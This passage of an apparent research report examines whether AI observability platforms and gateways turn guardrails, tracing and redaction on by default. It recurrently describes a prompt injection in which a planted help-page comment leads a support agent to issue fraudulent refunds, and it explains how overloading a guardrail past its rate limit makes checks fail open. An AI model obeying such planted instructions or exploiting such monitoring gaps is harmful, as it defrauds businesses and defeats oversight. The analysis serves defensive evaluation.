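| Arize Phoenix | Whatever the tracing library sends | No, but an optional evaluation looks for it | No | No | No check to overload |
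| Helicone | Yes, in its request logs | – | No, needs a request header | No, but blocks once the header is there | – |
| LiteLLM | – | No, needs a guardrail | No, needs a guardrail | No | Depends on the guardrail |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | – | – | No, and its optional checks look for harmful content | No | – |

### Whether the trace includes the text

OpenTelemetry leaves message text out by default, but it describes two ways to record prompts and replies. A team can put the text on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release, or for live use if the volume is manageable and the storage complies with privacy law. For busy or sensitive live applications, it recommends keeping the text in separate storage and putting only a reference on the span. The company can then let engineers see the traces without letting them read customers' conversations.

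An earlier version of the standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed tracing libraries to capture prompts and replies as long as developers could turn capture off. Under the current version, libraries should leave capture off by default and let developers turn it on. Microsoft's Aspire, a toolkit for building .NET applications, follows this rule. Its file *AITelemetryHelpers.cs* leaves capture off unless the developer sets an environment variable to "true".

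Platforms with their own tracing libraries don't have to follow the standard. Langfuse, for example, automatically collects the exact prompt through its OpenAI integration. Two teams that both trace their agents can therefore end up with very different records.

A trace without text can still support some alerts. If the shop normally pays 300 refunds a day and the count jumps to 800 overnight, a simple alert that counts calls by tool name would catch the jump. But it would miss ten fraudulent refunds spread over a month, because the daily count normally varies by more than that.

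### What an evaluation needs to read

Leaving text out protects customers if someone steals the traces, but it also removes the evidence that a safety evaluation needs. OpenObserve, an observability vendor, says that an engineer can usually fix a slow database query without reading the customer records it fetches, but explaining a bad model reply usually means reading the prompt and the reply. An LLM judge needs the text too. Without it, the shop's trace would show a search, a refund and a reply, but not that the customer had only asked about a parcel.

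A guardrail that runs during the request can read the text even if the trace leaves it out, but it may create another copy. When Datadog's AI Guard checks a message, it adds a span showing the content it checked, which Datadog keeps for 15 days by default. Datadog also processes every check in the United States, even for customers whose accounts are in other regions. Datadog says the outside model providers that AI Guard uses keep none of the data, but a European company might still need its lawyers' approval before turning the guardrail on.

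The 15-day default also limits investigations. If 60 fraudulent refunds were spread over six months, the shop would find only about five among its stored checks.

Storing the text separately from the traces could resolve part of the conflict. OpenTelemetry describes a hook, which is the developer's own code that receives the text and can upload it elsewhere. The hook should run even for requests whose traces the platform doesn't keep, so a shop that records one trace in 20 to save money could still have the text of the planted comment for every refund. But OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common format for references to the stored text, so an observability platform may not be able to find text that another tool stored.

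Redaction usually preserves more evidence for an investigator than leaving everything out, because it can remove a card number and keep the planted comment readable. The redaction method also matters. Datadog's *Sensitive Data Scanner* lets customers replace sensitive data in LLM traces with a fixed label or with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same input and that nobody can directly reverse.

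If a thief changes the email address on 60 accounts to one new address, replacing every address in the traces with a fixed label hides the change, because the old and new addresses look identical. Hashing the addresses instead gives the 60 accounts the same code, so an analyst can see the pattern without learning the address. A hash protects privacy less than a fixed label because it still links one person's records to each other, but it seems the better choice for any field that a thief might change.

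### Redaction that waits for a visit

Of these products, Datadog's scanner comes closest to a safety feature that works without the customer deciding to turn it on. Datadog creates a group of scanning rules for LLM traces when someone in the customer's organization first opens the scanner's settings page for Datadog's agent tracing product. The customer can edit or disable the rules but can't delete the group.

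A team that sends traces to Datadog for months without opening the privacy settings page may have no scanning at all. Datadog could close this gap by creating the scanning group when the first trace arrives. This would most help engineers who installed the product to find a bug and have never looked at those settings.

Even with scanning on, the cloud version of Datadog's scanner redacts logs only after they leave the customer's systems, though before they appear in Datadog's interface. Datadog sells a pipeline that can redact logs before they leave. To save money, customers can scan only a sample of their logs, but then the scanner can report sensitive data without removing it.

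AI Guard has a similar limitation. With the automatic setup, which supporters of bundling praise for taking so little work, it can report personal data in a prompt but can't redact it. To redact it, a developer has to call AI Guard from the application's own code.

In September 2026, Arize added an optional evaluation to Phoenix that checks recorded conversations for personal data, including in tool calls and retrieved pages (Arize, 2026). These are the right places to check, since Bandara and colleagues found unredacted names in similar traces. But the evaluation runs after Phoenix has stored the conversations, so someone still has to delete any personal data it finds.

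### Checks that wait for a developer

Helicone's *LLM Security* describes the shortest setup for a guardrail that blocks requests. The developer adds one header, a line of settings sent with a request. Helicone then runs the user's message through Prompt Guard, a small Meta model that looks for prompt injection and jailbreaks. If it detects a threat, Helicone blocks the request and returns an error. A second header adds Llama Guard, a larger Meta model that sorts threats into 14 categories. There is no monitor-only period, so the check can block requests as soon as a team turns it on.

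This protection works only with OpenAI's models, and it checks user messages, so it would probably miss a comment in a help page. Helicone reports that the basic check detects over 97% of jailbreak attempts, but gives no details of the test. The figure also doesn't cover the shop's attack, which was not a jailbreak.

The header also has to be on every request. A developer who builds a second agent and forgets the header leaves that agent unprotected. Helicone's *Moderations* describes another optional check that sends the user's latest message to OpenAI's own filter for harmful content. It runs only when the header is present and the provider is OpenAI. If the shop moved its agent to a Claude model, the header would stay in the code but the check would no longer run.

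Helicone lists support for other providers as coming soon, but that now looks doubtful. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* (2026), a directory of security tools, lists Helicone as in maintenance mode since Mintlify bought it. Helicone still receives security updates, new models and fixes.

Cloudflare leaves more of the decision to the developer. Its *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* (2025) describes a setup in which the developer enables the feature, chooses whether to check prompts, replies or both, picks categories of harmful content, and chooses whether to flag or block each one. A team using Cloudflare therefore considers blocking when it sets up the guardrail, while a team using Datadog has to come back later and change the mode.

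In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao explains that Cloudflare built Guardrails because models are unpredictable and users may ask for something wildly inappropriate. Neither reason applies to the planted comment, since the customer's question was polite.

LiteLLM offers the most choice of these platforms, listing more than 50 guardrails that a developer can add to the gateway. Most come from outside companies such as Lakera and CrowdStrike. At least two only shorten prompts to save tokens. The shop could use another, a set of rules about which tools a model may call, to block the refund tool entirely. Only enterprise customers can use the one that removes passwords and access keys from prompts. A small team has to compare dozens of products before it gets any protection, which is the extra work that bundling was supposed to remove.

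MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine learning, includes guardrails with its gateway, so developers don't have to buy them separately. But they do have to add the guardrails to each endpoint, an address where the gateway accepts calls. A new endpoint has no guardrails until someone adds them.

Langfuse leaves blocking to outside libraries and evaluates traces afterwards. It advises teams to have people label a share of live traces and compare those labels with the library's scores, a sensible way to find what the library misses. In November 2026, Langfuse announced in its *Changelog* a public test of its own gateway, which traces every call automatically and can restrict which models each key may use. Because calls pass through its servers, Langfuse could now add a check that stops attacks before they reach the model, but none of the updates it has announced does this.

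LangSmith and W&B Weave, the tracing tool from Weights & Biases, also seem to be mainly for looking at what happened. The Agent Security Index describes LangSmith as tracing and real-time monitoring, and Weave as a toolkit for tracing and evaluation. Neither one-line entry mentions blocking, though that doesn't rule out optional guardrails. The same directory lists a smaller rival, Fiddler AI, as having guardrails that enforce a policy in under 80 milliseconds. It reports that Fiddler's free plan includes them, so a vendor can evidently afford to give this feature away.

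AI Guard has broader coverage than the other checks described here, with eleven categories of attack, including instructions hidden in retrieved pages. However, it reads only text and images and doesn't open PDF or Word files. If a hiring agent passed CVs to a model as PDFs, AI Guard would not detect an instruction an applicant had hidden in one, unless the agent's software extracted the text first.

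### When a guardrail is overloaded

Datadog's AI Guard stops checking and returns an error above its limit of 700 checks a minute. Datadog's ready-made integrations fail open, so the model or tool call then goes ahead unchecked. If the developer called AI Guard from the application's own code, that code receives the error and can stop the call or let it proceed.

The shop's 4,200 checks a minute are six times the limit. Suppose the shop turns blocking on and AI Guard recognises every attack it examines. If the limit drops checks at random, each of the two checks that could stop the refund has a one in six chance of running, so neither runs in (5/6)² ≈ 69% of attacks. Those attacks would succeed even though the shop's dashboard showed a guardrail in blocking mode. With ten attacks a month, about seven would succeed, costing the shop roughly $1,670 in total.

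The shop could fix this by asking for a higher limit or by checking less. If one request in 100 leads to a refund, checking only the refund calls would take about seven checks a minute. But a developer would have to write those checks into the code, which is the work the automatic setup was meant to avoid.

Failing open is common. OpenAI's guardrails library also fails open by default, and the descriptions of four third-party guardrails in LiteLLM's list advertise a fail-open mode.

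There is a good argument for letting requests through by default when a guardrail is down. Suppose a shop's guardrail is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If the shop refuses every request it can't check, it turns away about 30,000 requests, which at a hypothetical cost of ten cents each comes to $3,000. If it lets them through, on average 0.1% of the month's ten attacks go unchecked, for an expected loss of $2.40.

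The argument depends on the outage being unrelated to the attack, but an attacker who knows the limit can cause the overload. At six checks per request, one laptop can use up all 700 checks by sending 117 harmless questions in a minute. The shop would do better to decide tool by tool, letting an unchecked search of the help pages go ahead but holding an unchecked refund for a member of staff.

### Who can open the platform

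Defaults also determine who can access the platform. Arize recently changed this default for Phoenix, which used to start with authentication off, so anyone who could reach the server could read the traces. *Authentication*, an older Arize guide, explains that it was off because a developer might be trying Phoenix for the first time or running it inside a private network.

When a team added a login to an existing Phoenix deployment, Phoenix stopped collecting traces until the team created access keys, and Arize recommended scheduling downtime. Teams that had started without a login therefore had a reason to put off adding one.

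Version 21.0.0, released on 30 October 2026, reversed the default. According to the Agent Security Index, Phoenix now accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, unless the developer chooses otherwise. If the developer opens it to a network, Phoenix turns on authentication and requires a new administrator password before the first login. Arize labels this a breaking change in its release notes, meaning existing setups may stop working after the upgrade. Arize accepted that risk to protect people who would never have read the guide. Teams that don't upgrade keep the old default.

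Langfuse is more open by default when a company runs it on its own server, because anyone who can reach the server can sign up with an email address and a password. Langfuse tells administrators to restrict sign-ups before exposing the server to others. A new account probably doesn't give access to existing projects, which work by invitation, but a stranger could use it to try to get further access.

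Self-hosted versions of Langfuse don't run evaluation code written by users until an administrator allows it. But Langfuse's check on the addresses it uses for storage is off unless an administrator configures it, and Langfuse plans to make that default strict in a future major version.

### When the platform is the weak point

Observability platforms and gateways often hold the keys applications use to call models, and sometimes customers' conversations. Three incidents within about six weeks in the spring of 2026 showed that this makes them attractive targets.

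On 24 March, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the site Python developers install packages from. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions stayed up for about 40 minutes. They appear to have contained code that searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a domain LiteLLM didn't own. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used in its own release process.

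Developers who never chose LiteLLM could also have installed it, because other AI tools depend on it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the gateway) were not affected, because the image fixes the exact version of each component. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) write in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC that day. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments.

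The second incident, in April, involved a flaw in the code that checks whether a caller has a valid key. The gateway pasted the caller's key directly into a database query, so an attacker could send database commands in place of a key. As in prompt injection, the program treated an outsider's data as instructions. According to MITRE's official description, *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the attacker needed no account and could read the gateway's database, which could give access to the credentials the gateway managed.

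Attacks began within 36 hours of the public announcement, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2026) records that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May, with a deadline of 11 May for fixing it. On the same day, Arize released a version of Phoenix that required a newer LiteLLM, to fix several flaws. So a team using Phoenix could have had LiteLLM's weaknesses on its server without setting up a gateway.

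The third involved Braintrust, an evaluation and observability platform, which discovered on 4 May that hackers had entered one of its AWS accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the hackers probably gained access to the keys customers had stored there for calling model providers. Braintrust confirmed that the incident had affected one customer, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their model use. The company locked the account, replaced its own credentials and asked customers to replace theirs (SecurityWeek; Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool becomes a "credential warehouse". His company sells security products, but the description fits this incident.

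More platforms are now taking on this role. Langfuse's new gateway gives developers its own keys in place of the provider's, and since August Phoenix has been able to pass calls to model providers using credentials stored on its server. The provider's key therefore no longer has to be stored in every application, where a developer might leak it. Langfuse also lets customers set expiry dates on its keys and limit what the keys can do. But an attacker who breaks into the platform can take all the providers' keys at once.

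These incidents suggest that a team can end up less secure if it adopts a platform partly for its safety features and never turns them on. Its keys and conversations can leak from one more place, and its agent has no extra protection.

### Why vendors choose cautious defaults

Vendors give several reasons for leaving protections off, and OpenTelemetry's are the strongest. Message text is expensive to store, regulations may restrict it, and the people who maintain a server often shouldn't be able to read what customers wrote. A tracing library can't detect whether it is running in a hospital or in a student's weekend project, so it makes sense to design it for the hospital.

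Delay is another reason. Langfuse points out that some checks must finish before the application can call the model, while others delay the reply. It suggests using traces to see whether each check is worth the wait. Faster checks like Datadog's have made delay less of a reason.

The main reason for monitor-only mode is trust, and Datadog's advice to monitor before blocking is sensible for the first month. But the default has no end date, so a team that forgets about it will still only be monitoring a year later. After 30 days, Datadog could show an administrator the requests that blocking would have stopped and ask them to choose between monitoring and blocking. This would take little work and let customers who prefer monitoring keep it.

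Arize's old reason was that a user might only be trying Phoenix out. That applies to almost any free tool, and it stops being a good reason once many trials have turned into live systems.

### The stage each default reaches

| Feature | Stage if the developer changes nothing | What the next stage takes |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails used with Langfuse | Available | Installing a library and writing code around it |
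| LiteLLM's outside guardrails | Available | Choosing a supplier and configuring it |
| Guardrails in Helicone, Cloudflare's gateway and MLflow | Owned | A header, a settings page, or a change to each endpoint |
| Datadog's AI Guard | Available, or owned if the customer's contract includes it | Connecting it, which brings it to "switched on", then changing the policy to block |
| Datadog's data scanner | Owned | Opening a settings page |
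| Login protection in Phoenix 21 | Blocking | Nothing |

Phoenix is the only one of these products with a default that counts as "blocking", and that default stops strangers from reading the traces. It does not protect against a comment planted on a help page. None of the products has a guardrail on by default that would have prevented the shop's $240 loss.

The best argument for bundling relies on a guardrail being on by default. Azure's content filters show that a vendor can turn on blocking for everyone, but the observability platforms have not done so, which weakens that argument. The platforms' critics are right that teams start without blocking, but they may overestimate how hard it is to get real protection, since Helicone's customers can turn on blocking by adding a line to a request.

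A platform could compromise between monitoring everything and blocking everything. During setup, it could ask the developer which tools take irreversible actions, then block suspicious calls to those tools from the first day and only monitor the rest. The shop would name only its refund tool. It would need about seven checks a minute, far below Datadog's limit, and a wrong block would delay a refund instead of cutting off a conversation.

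## What developers use once they have a platform

Observability platforms mostly leave blocking off by default. Surveys show that most teams building agents trace them and fewer test them. Evidence on guardrails is thinner, but it suggests that teams rely mainly on having people approve an agent's actions and on limiting what the agent can do.

### Tracing and testing

The most detailed figures come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a public survey that ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025 and drew 1,340 responses. About 63% of respondents worked in technology, and 49% worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. LangChain sells LangSmith, a tracing product, so it benefits if developers believe tracing agents is already common.

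| | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluations | 52.4% | – |
| Online evaluations | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

In LangChain's survey, 89% of respondents had observability and about 70% did some kind of evaluation (29.5% did none), a gap of about 18 points. LangChain's summary shows a gap of 37 points because it compares the 89% with the 52% who ran offline evaluations. The gap is much wider for online evaluations. Among teams with agents in production, 94% had observability and 44.8% ran online evaluations.

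Even the online figure may be too high. About 57% of respondents had agents in production. If 44.8% of them ran online evaluations, and 37.3% of all respondents did, then about 27% of those without agents in production must have run them too. Online evaluations score live traffic, which an agent still in development doesn't have. Some of these respondents may have been testing pilots or running other LLM applications, but others probably interpreted the question too broadly.

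An earlier survey of more than 1,300 people, LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024), found that 39.8% ran offline evaluations and 32.5% ran online ones. Between the surveys, offline evaluation rose by about 13 points and online evaluation by about 5. These changes are rough because different people answered each time, but it makes sense that testing before release would spread faster, since a developer can run a test set on a laptop without touching the live application.

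The 2024 report also says that most companies used guardrails, but doesn't give a percentage. The text of the later report gives no number for guardrail use.

### How to read the gap

LangChain's figures show that having observability doesn't automatically lead a team to test. At least one in six respondents with live agents had observability but did no evaluation. That share should be lower if tracing naturally drew teams into a platform's other features.

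The gap is weak evidence of how many teams use guardrails, though, because the share of teams with guardrails could be higher or lower than the share that evaluate. A team could run a guardrail without scoring any outputs, or score every reply for tone and accuracy without testing how its agent responds to a planted comment. LangChain describes LLM judges as a way to assess quality, factual accuracy and adherence to guidelines, and only the guidelines are likely to include safety rules.

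The 89% also isn't a count of teams that own a bundle, because "some form of observability" could mean a log file that an engineer reads when something breaks, or an older monitoring tool with a new use. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), developers reported adapting existing tools to monitor their agents, including Sentry (32%), which catches software errors, and New Relic (13%). Sentry came first again in an April 2026 survey of 1,100 people for Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), though the article's text and charts give different shares. These results support the claim that developers prefer to extend a tool they know. They also mean that many developers have a product they chose for reasons unrelated to language models or prompt injection.

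Developers use the term "evaluation" just as loosely. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,048 people in which the most common evaluation method was "vibe review", which means looking at some outputs and deciding whether they seem right. A reviewer can catch a rude reply this way, but would catch the $240 refund only if they happened to open that trace and read the tool call.

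*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how teams check their agents. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then concentrated on 86 systems already in production or a pilot. Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies helped fund the work, but no specialist observability company ran it. Among the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. With so few responses, sampling error alone could put the true figure for judges anywhere between about 34% and 70%. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, live comparisons of two versions and monitoring.

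The word "guardrail" can be similarly misleading. Pan and colleagues found that very long prompts were typical of agents that serve outside clients, because those agents need extensive guardrails. These guardrails are instructions to the model, such as "never issue a refund without an order number", rather than separate checks that can block a request, and a planted comment may lead the model to ignore them. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* also lists safety guardrails among the contents of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers send with each call. System prompts made up 69% of the text its customers' models read. A developer who has written such instructions could truthfully say in a survey that the application has guardrails.

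### Who answers the surveys

Survey results depend heavily on where a company looks for respondents. Lakera, the guardrail company that Check Point bought, recruited respondents for its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) from its professional network, mailing lists and players of Gandalf, its game about tricking a language model. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) started with 1,837 engineering and AI leaders, and only 95 of them had agents serving real users. Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, describes a survey of 260 engineers, architects and managers at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The surveys got very different answers even about whether an agent is live.

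| Survey | When | Responses | What the sponsor sells | Agents in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,340 | Tracing and evaluation | 57% |
| Lakera | June–Aug 2025 | 183 | Guardrails | 14% |
| Cleanlab | Aug 2025 | 1,837 | Tools for catching unreliable AI answers | 5% |
| Sekuj (Monte Carlo) | 2026 | 260 | Data and AI observability | Nearly half of engineers and architects, plus 39% in limited production |

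A few months of progress can't explain the difference between Cleanlab's 5% and LangChain's 57%. LangChain's survey probably attracted people who build agents with its tools, and Cleanlab seems to have used a strict definition of "live".

The same kind of selection could inflate the 89%. Suppose half of all developers used observability, and those who did were eight times as likely to fill in LangChain's survey. Then eight of every nine respondents, or about 89%, would have observability. In Elastic's survey, 8% of respondents had finished enabling it for language models.

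Selection bias is less of a problem for the gap between tracing and evaluation, because the same people answered both questions. LangSmith supports both, so LangChain had no obvious reason to make evaluation look rare, though it may have wanted readers to think they were falling behind.

### Having a trace and finding the fault

Most of LangChain's respondents said they had detailed tracing, but many people at large companies report difficulty tracing failures. In the Monte Carlo survey, only 47% of the people building agents said they could easily trace a failure from end to end. The rest had to combine several tools and logs or search at length by hand. About 52% learned of failures from customer complaints and 42% from engineers' manual work, both more common than automated detection.

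The two surveys have different samples, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Both could also be right about the same company. An engineer may see every step inside the support agent but be unable to follow a refund into the payment system, which another team runs and monitors with a different product.

Survey answers also depend on the respondent's role. Sekuj reports that 58% of leaders but only 46% of builders said their organisation had agreed criteria for when an agent was ready for real use. Among the most senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene. Half of those leaders had already discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. A survey of leaders alone may therefore overstate how well a company's controls work.

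When Dynatrace bought Arize, it cited a survey in which it had asked only leaders. According to Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* (2026), 69% of them used observability while setting up their agents, and 57% used it once the agents were operating. Use was lower in operation even though an agent can do far more damage with real customers than in a test. Some teams may treat tracing as a tool for building an agent and pay less attention to it after launch.

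Few teams seem satisfied with their observability and guardrails. In Cleanlab's survey of 95 teams, fewer than one in three were satisfied, and nearly half were considering alternatives. Cleanlab sold a competing kind of product, so it had an interest in that result, but the Monte Carlo figures make it believable.

In Lakera's survey, organisations that had suffered a security incident with generative AI were more worried than others but not reliably better prepared. This is discouraging for supporters of bundling, who hope that a team will take protection seriously once a guardrail shows it its first real attack. The result is weak because only about 15% of respondents, or around 27 organisations, reported an incident. Still, it goes against the interest of Lakera, which would have benefited from finding that incidents spur people to buy protection.

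### People and permissions before detectors

Developers mostly control their agents by means other than the detectors that platforms sell. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), which gives more results from the survey that Yaron presented, found that the two leading controls were human approval and not giving agents certain permissions. Use of other methods was scattered, and the report concludes that there is no consensus on how to monitor agents or set up guardrails. Amplify invests in companies that sell to AI engineers, and it ran the survey with the software companies Notion and Vercel.

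Stack Overflow found that 60% of respondents stop agents from making unapproved changes to a system, which is the closest thing to a count of how many developers use blocking. Most of these respondents were describing coding agents they use themselves, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, not agents they had built for customers. These tools commonly prompt for approval before running a command, so some of the 60% may simply have left that setting unchanged. Madatha found that configuration files for coding agents rarely declare permissions, which also suggests that many developers rely on the tool's own approval prompts.

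Pan and colleagues found similar habits in systems built for work. About 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The teams they interviewed said security came mostly from how they had designed the system. One team's agent could read production systems but not change them, and wrote reports for engineers to act on. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Several teams tested an agent's changes in an isolated copy before allowing them.

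These findings weaken the critics' argument that a bundled guardrail displaces limits on what an agent can do. If teams usually adopt approval and permissions first, a guardrail will more often add to them than replace them. The findings also mean that a team with its guardrail off may be fairly safe if a person approves its agent's riskier actions.

However, older limits on agents are disappearing. In LangChain's 2024 survey, very few respondents let their agents read, write and delete freely, and most allowed only reading or required approval for larger actions. Amplify reports that among teams with agents, the share whose agents could write data rose from 52% in 2025 to 89% in 2026. Agent use also grew, to 95% of respondents, though even Yaron thought that figure seemed high. If we take these figures at face value, about 85% of respondents now have an agent that can write data, more than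 three times the share a year earlier.

Developers then have to rely more on human approval, which takes a lot of staff time. If a member of the shop's staff needs 30 seconds to approve a refund, 300 refunds a day take two and a half hours, and 10,000 take 83 hours, or more than ten full-time jobs. People who approve refunds all day will also start clicking without reading. Dynatrace's respondents said that people verify 69% of their agents' decisions. That may be true of agents that make a few important decisions, but people can't keep it up for an agent that handles a million requests a day. At that volume, a detector could choose which refunds a person sees, so guardrails may become more useful as agents do more.

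### What vendors can count

Vendors can measure what their customers use without asking them. Datadog's report on AI engineering draws on records from more than a thousand customers. It counts their models, frameworks, tokens and errors, but not their evaluations or guardrails. Datadog acknowledges that its customers tend to take software infrastructure seriously and use cloud services more than most companies.

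Datadog's data on prompt caching offers indirect evidence of why features go unused. Caching lets a model provider reuse text it has already processed, which makes calls cheaper and faster without changing the model's behaviour. Only 28% of calls to models that support caching used any cached text. Some prompts change too much between calls to benefit. But if many teams miss out on these savings, it is unsurprising that they also leave off a guardrail that adds delay and sometimes blocks a real customer, even if they value safety.

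Databricks, which sells a platform for data and AI, published much more favorable numbers. Its *State of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 20,000 customers and reports that use of the company's AI Gateway grew sevenfold in nine months. Companies using Databricks' governance tools put over 12 times as many AI projects into production as other companies, and those using evaluation tools nearly six times as many.

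The sevenfold growth is reported without a starting figure, so it could be a rise from 1% of customers to 7% or from 10% to 70%. Gateways also have several uses, so a customer who installed one to cap spending counts as a user of "governance" even if no guardrail has ever checked a request.

The 12-fold difference could appear even if governance tools had no effect. For example, a market might have 100 large companies with 60 AI projects each and 900 small companies with two each. If 90 companies in each group use the tools, the 180 users average 31 projects and the 820 non-users average 2.7. Company size alone accounts for that ratio of more than 11 to 1. Databricks calls governance and evaluation "key drivers" of getting AI into production, but its data can't show that they are.

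A survey by Sinch, a communications company, also shows the danger of treating a correlation as cause and effect. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of large companies had withdrawn or shut down an agent after launch, and that the figure rose to 81% among those with mature governance. The article's explanation is that companies with better oversight notice when something breaks, which is more sensible than concluding that good governance makes agents fail. Anyone who accepts that explanation should be equally careful about inferring cause and effect from the Databricks figures.

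Inngest's *2026 Durable Execution Benchmark Report* (2026) comes closer to studying a bundle. Teams that had observability built into the tools that coordinate their agents, ran evaluations and diagnosed failures quickly were three times as likely to be confident that their systems could handle more traffic. Inngest sells coordination tools with built-in observability. The result also combines three practices, and one of them, diagnosing failures quickly, is a reason for confidence with or without a bundle.

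None of these studies compares similar teams with and without a bundle, as a vendor could by randomly assigning guardrails to its customers.

### Differences by company size

Large companies seem to use more kinds of control than small ones. In LangChain's 2024 survey, companies with fewer than 100 employees focused on tracing. Those with more than 2,000 relied heavily on read-only permissions and tended to combine guardrails with offline evaluations. LangChain, drawing partly on conversations with its customers, attributes the difference to small companies wanting to ship quickly and learn by looking at the data.

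A year later, large and small companies still differed in what held them back. Quality was the most common obstacle at companies of every size. At those with more than 2,000 employees, security came second, with 24.9% naming it, while smaller companies were more likely to struggle with slow responses.

Lakera's results show a less clear pattern by company size. About one in five large enterprises considered itself well prepared for new threats, more than in other groups. Mid-sized companies did worst, with over 40% underprepared. Startups split between a large unprepared group and a small, very confident one. With 183 responses in total, each group is small, and Lakera warns against reading much into differences of a few points. Mid-sized companies may have done worst because they have enough customers to attract attackers but no security team that understands language models.

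Regulation may explain some of the apparent effect of company size. In Cleanlab's survey, 42% of teams in regulated industries planned to add approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of other teams. Banks and insurers are often both large and regulated, and the published figures don't separate the effects of size and regulation.

If small companies use their platform only to trace their agents, they could benefit most from a bundled guardrail, because they are the least likely to buy one separately. They also have the fewest people to set one up, so a guardrail that needs configuring will probably help them less than one that works from the start.

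### Why teams leave safety features unused

The best-supported reason is that teams have a more urgent problem, getting the agent to work, and including a guardrail in the price doesn't change that. About a third of LangChain's respondents named quality as their main obstacle. Pan and colleagues' interviewees said they currently put correctness ahead of security. In the accompanying survey, 38% ranked technical performance, such as reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The two studies are very different, and only LangChain's comes from a vendor of these tools, yet both support this explanation.

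Many of these teams also have reason to think their risk is low. In Pan and colleagues' sample, 52% of deployed agents had employees as their users, and an employee is less likely than a stranger to attack the company's own agent. But having employees as users gives little protection against a planted comment, because the user in that attack is innocent. It is also less reassuring because 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

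A shortage of skilled people and the complexity of integration come next, named as challenges by 39% and 27% of respondents in Lakera's survey. Preparedness was much lower among those who named both. Lakera profits from the impression that security is hard to do alone, but the answers are plausible. A bundle clearly helps with integration but less with skills, because somebody still has to decide whether a suspicious refund came from an attacker or an unusual customer.

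Evaluation is often difficult because nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was right. Developers can check a coding agent's work by running tests, but Pan and colleagues describe an AI agent used in insurance whose mistakes come to light only later, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling examples. A platform can run an evaluation on every trace, but it can't supply the correct answers needed for comparison.

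Delay is a weaker reason to leave blocking off than vendors' attention to it suggests. It was the second most common obstacle in LangChain's survey, at 20%. But 66% of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied could take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 teams they interviewed needed real-time answers. A half-second check hardly matters for an agent that prepares insurance paperwork overnight, though it does for one that talks on the telephone. Many teams could therefore turn on blocking without anyone noticing the wait.

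Deadlines probably matter more. In the Monte Carlo survey, 64% of all respondents and 75% of software developers and engineers said their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt ready to support. Salesforce reports that companies had an average of two forms of oversight, such as live monitoring or audit logs, before launching their agents, and three afterwards. Companies with lighter oversight earned back their investment in 7.2 months, compared with 9.3 months for those with heavier oversight. The oversight didn't necessarily cause the two-month difference, since simple projects may both need less of it and pay off sooner. But a manager who sees those numbers may still conclude that safety features can wait until after launch.

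Developers also tend to keep default settings. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using Azure kept a default that gives its AI service long-lived access keys, although short-lived credentials are safer. This supports the case for turning guardrails on by default.

Finally, some teams that look like non-users have built their own tools. Most of Cleanlab's teams used custom methods to check accuracy. Yaron found that companies tend to keep evaluations in-house because these are close to what makes their product useful, and that teams that build a tool show little interest in buying one. In a vendor's records, such a team looks like a customer that pays for tracing but has never opened the evaluation page, even if its engineers test every release.

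## Whether the safety features work when switched on

How much protection a team loses by leaving a guardrail off depends on how well the guardrail works. Independent tests suggest that filters for clearly harmful content work well. Prompt injection detectors range from very good to nearly useless, and the same product can do very well on one test and very badly on another. Even a good detector is hard to trust to block requests, because attacks are so rare in ordinary traffic that most of its alarms are false.

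### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors look for text with a fixed form. Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails* includes sample patterns for email addresses, phone numbers, US Social Security numbers and payment card numbers. These patterns run in under a millisecond. The card pattern matches any run of 13 to 16 digits, so at the shop it would also mask a 14-digit parcel number. Also testing the check digit would leave about nine in ten such numbers unmasked. Names have no fixed form, so finding them takes a trained model.

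Patterns are less effective at detecting attacks. Arize shows that a strict pattern that blocks any message containing words such as "ignore" or "override" would also block a customer's message asking, "Can you ignore the duplicate charge and just process one?"

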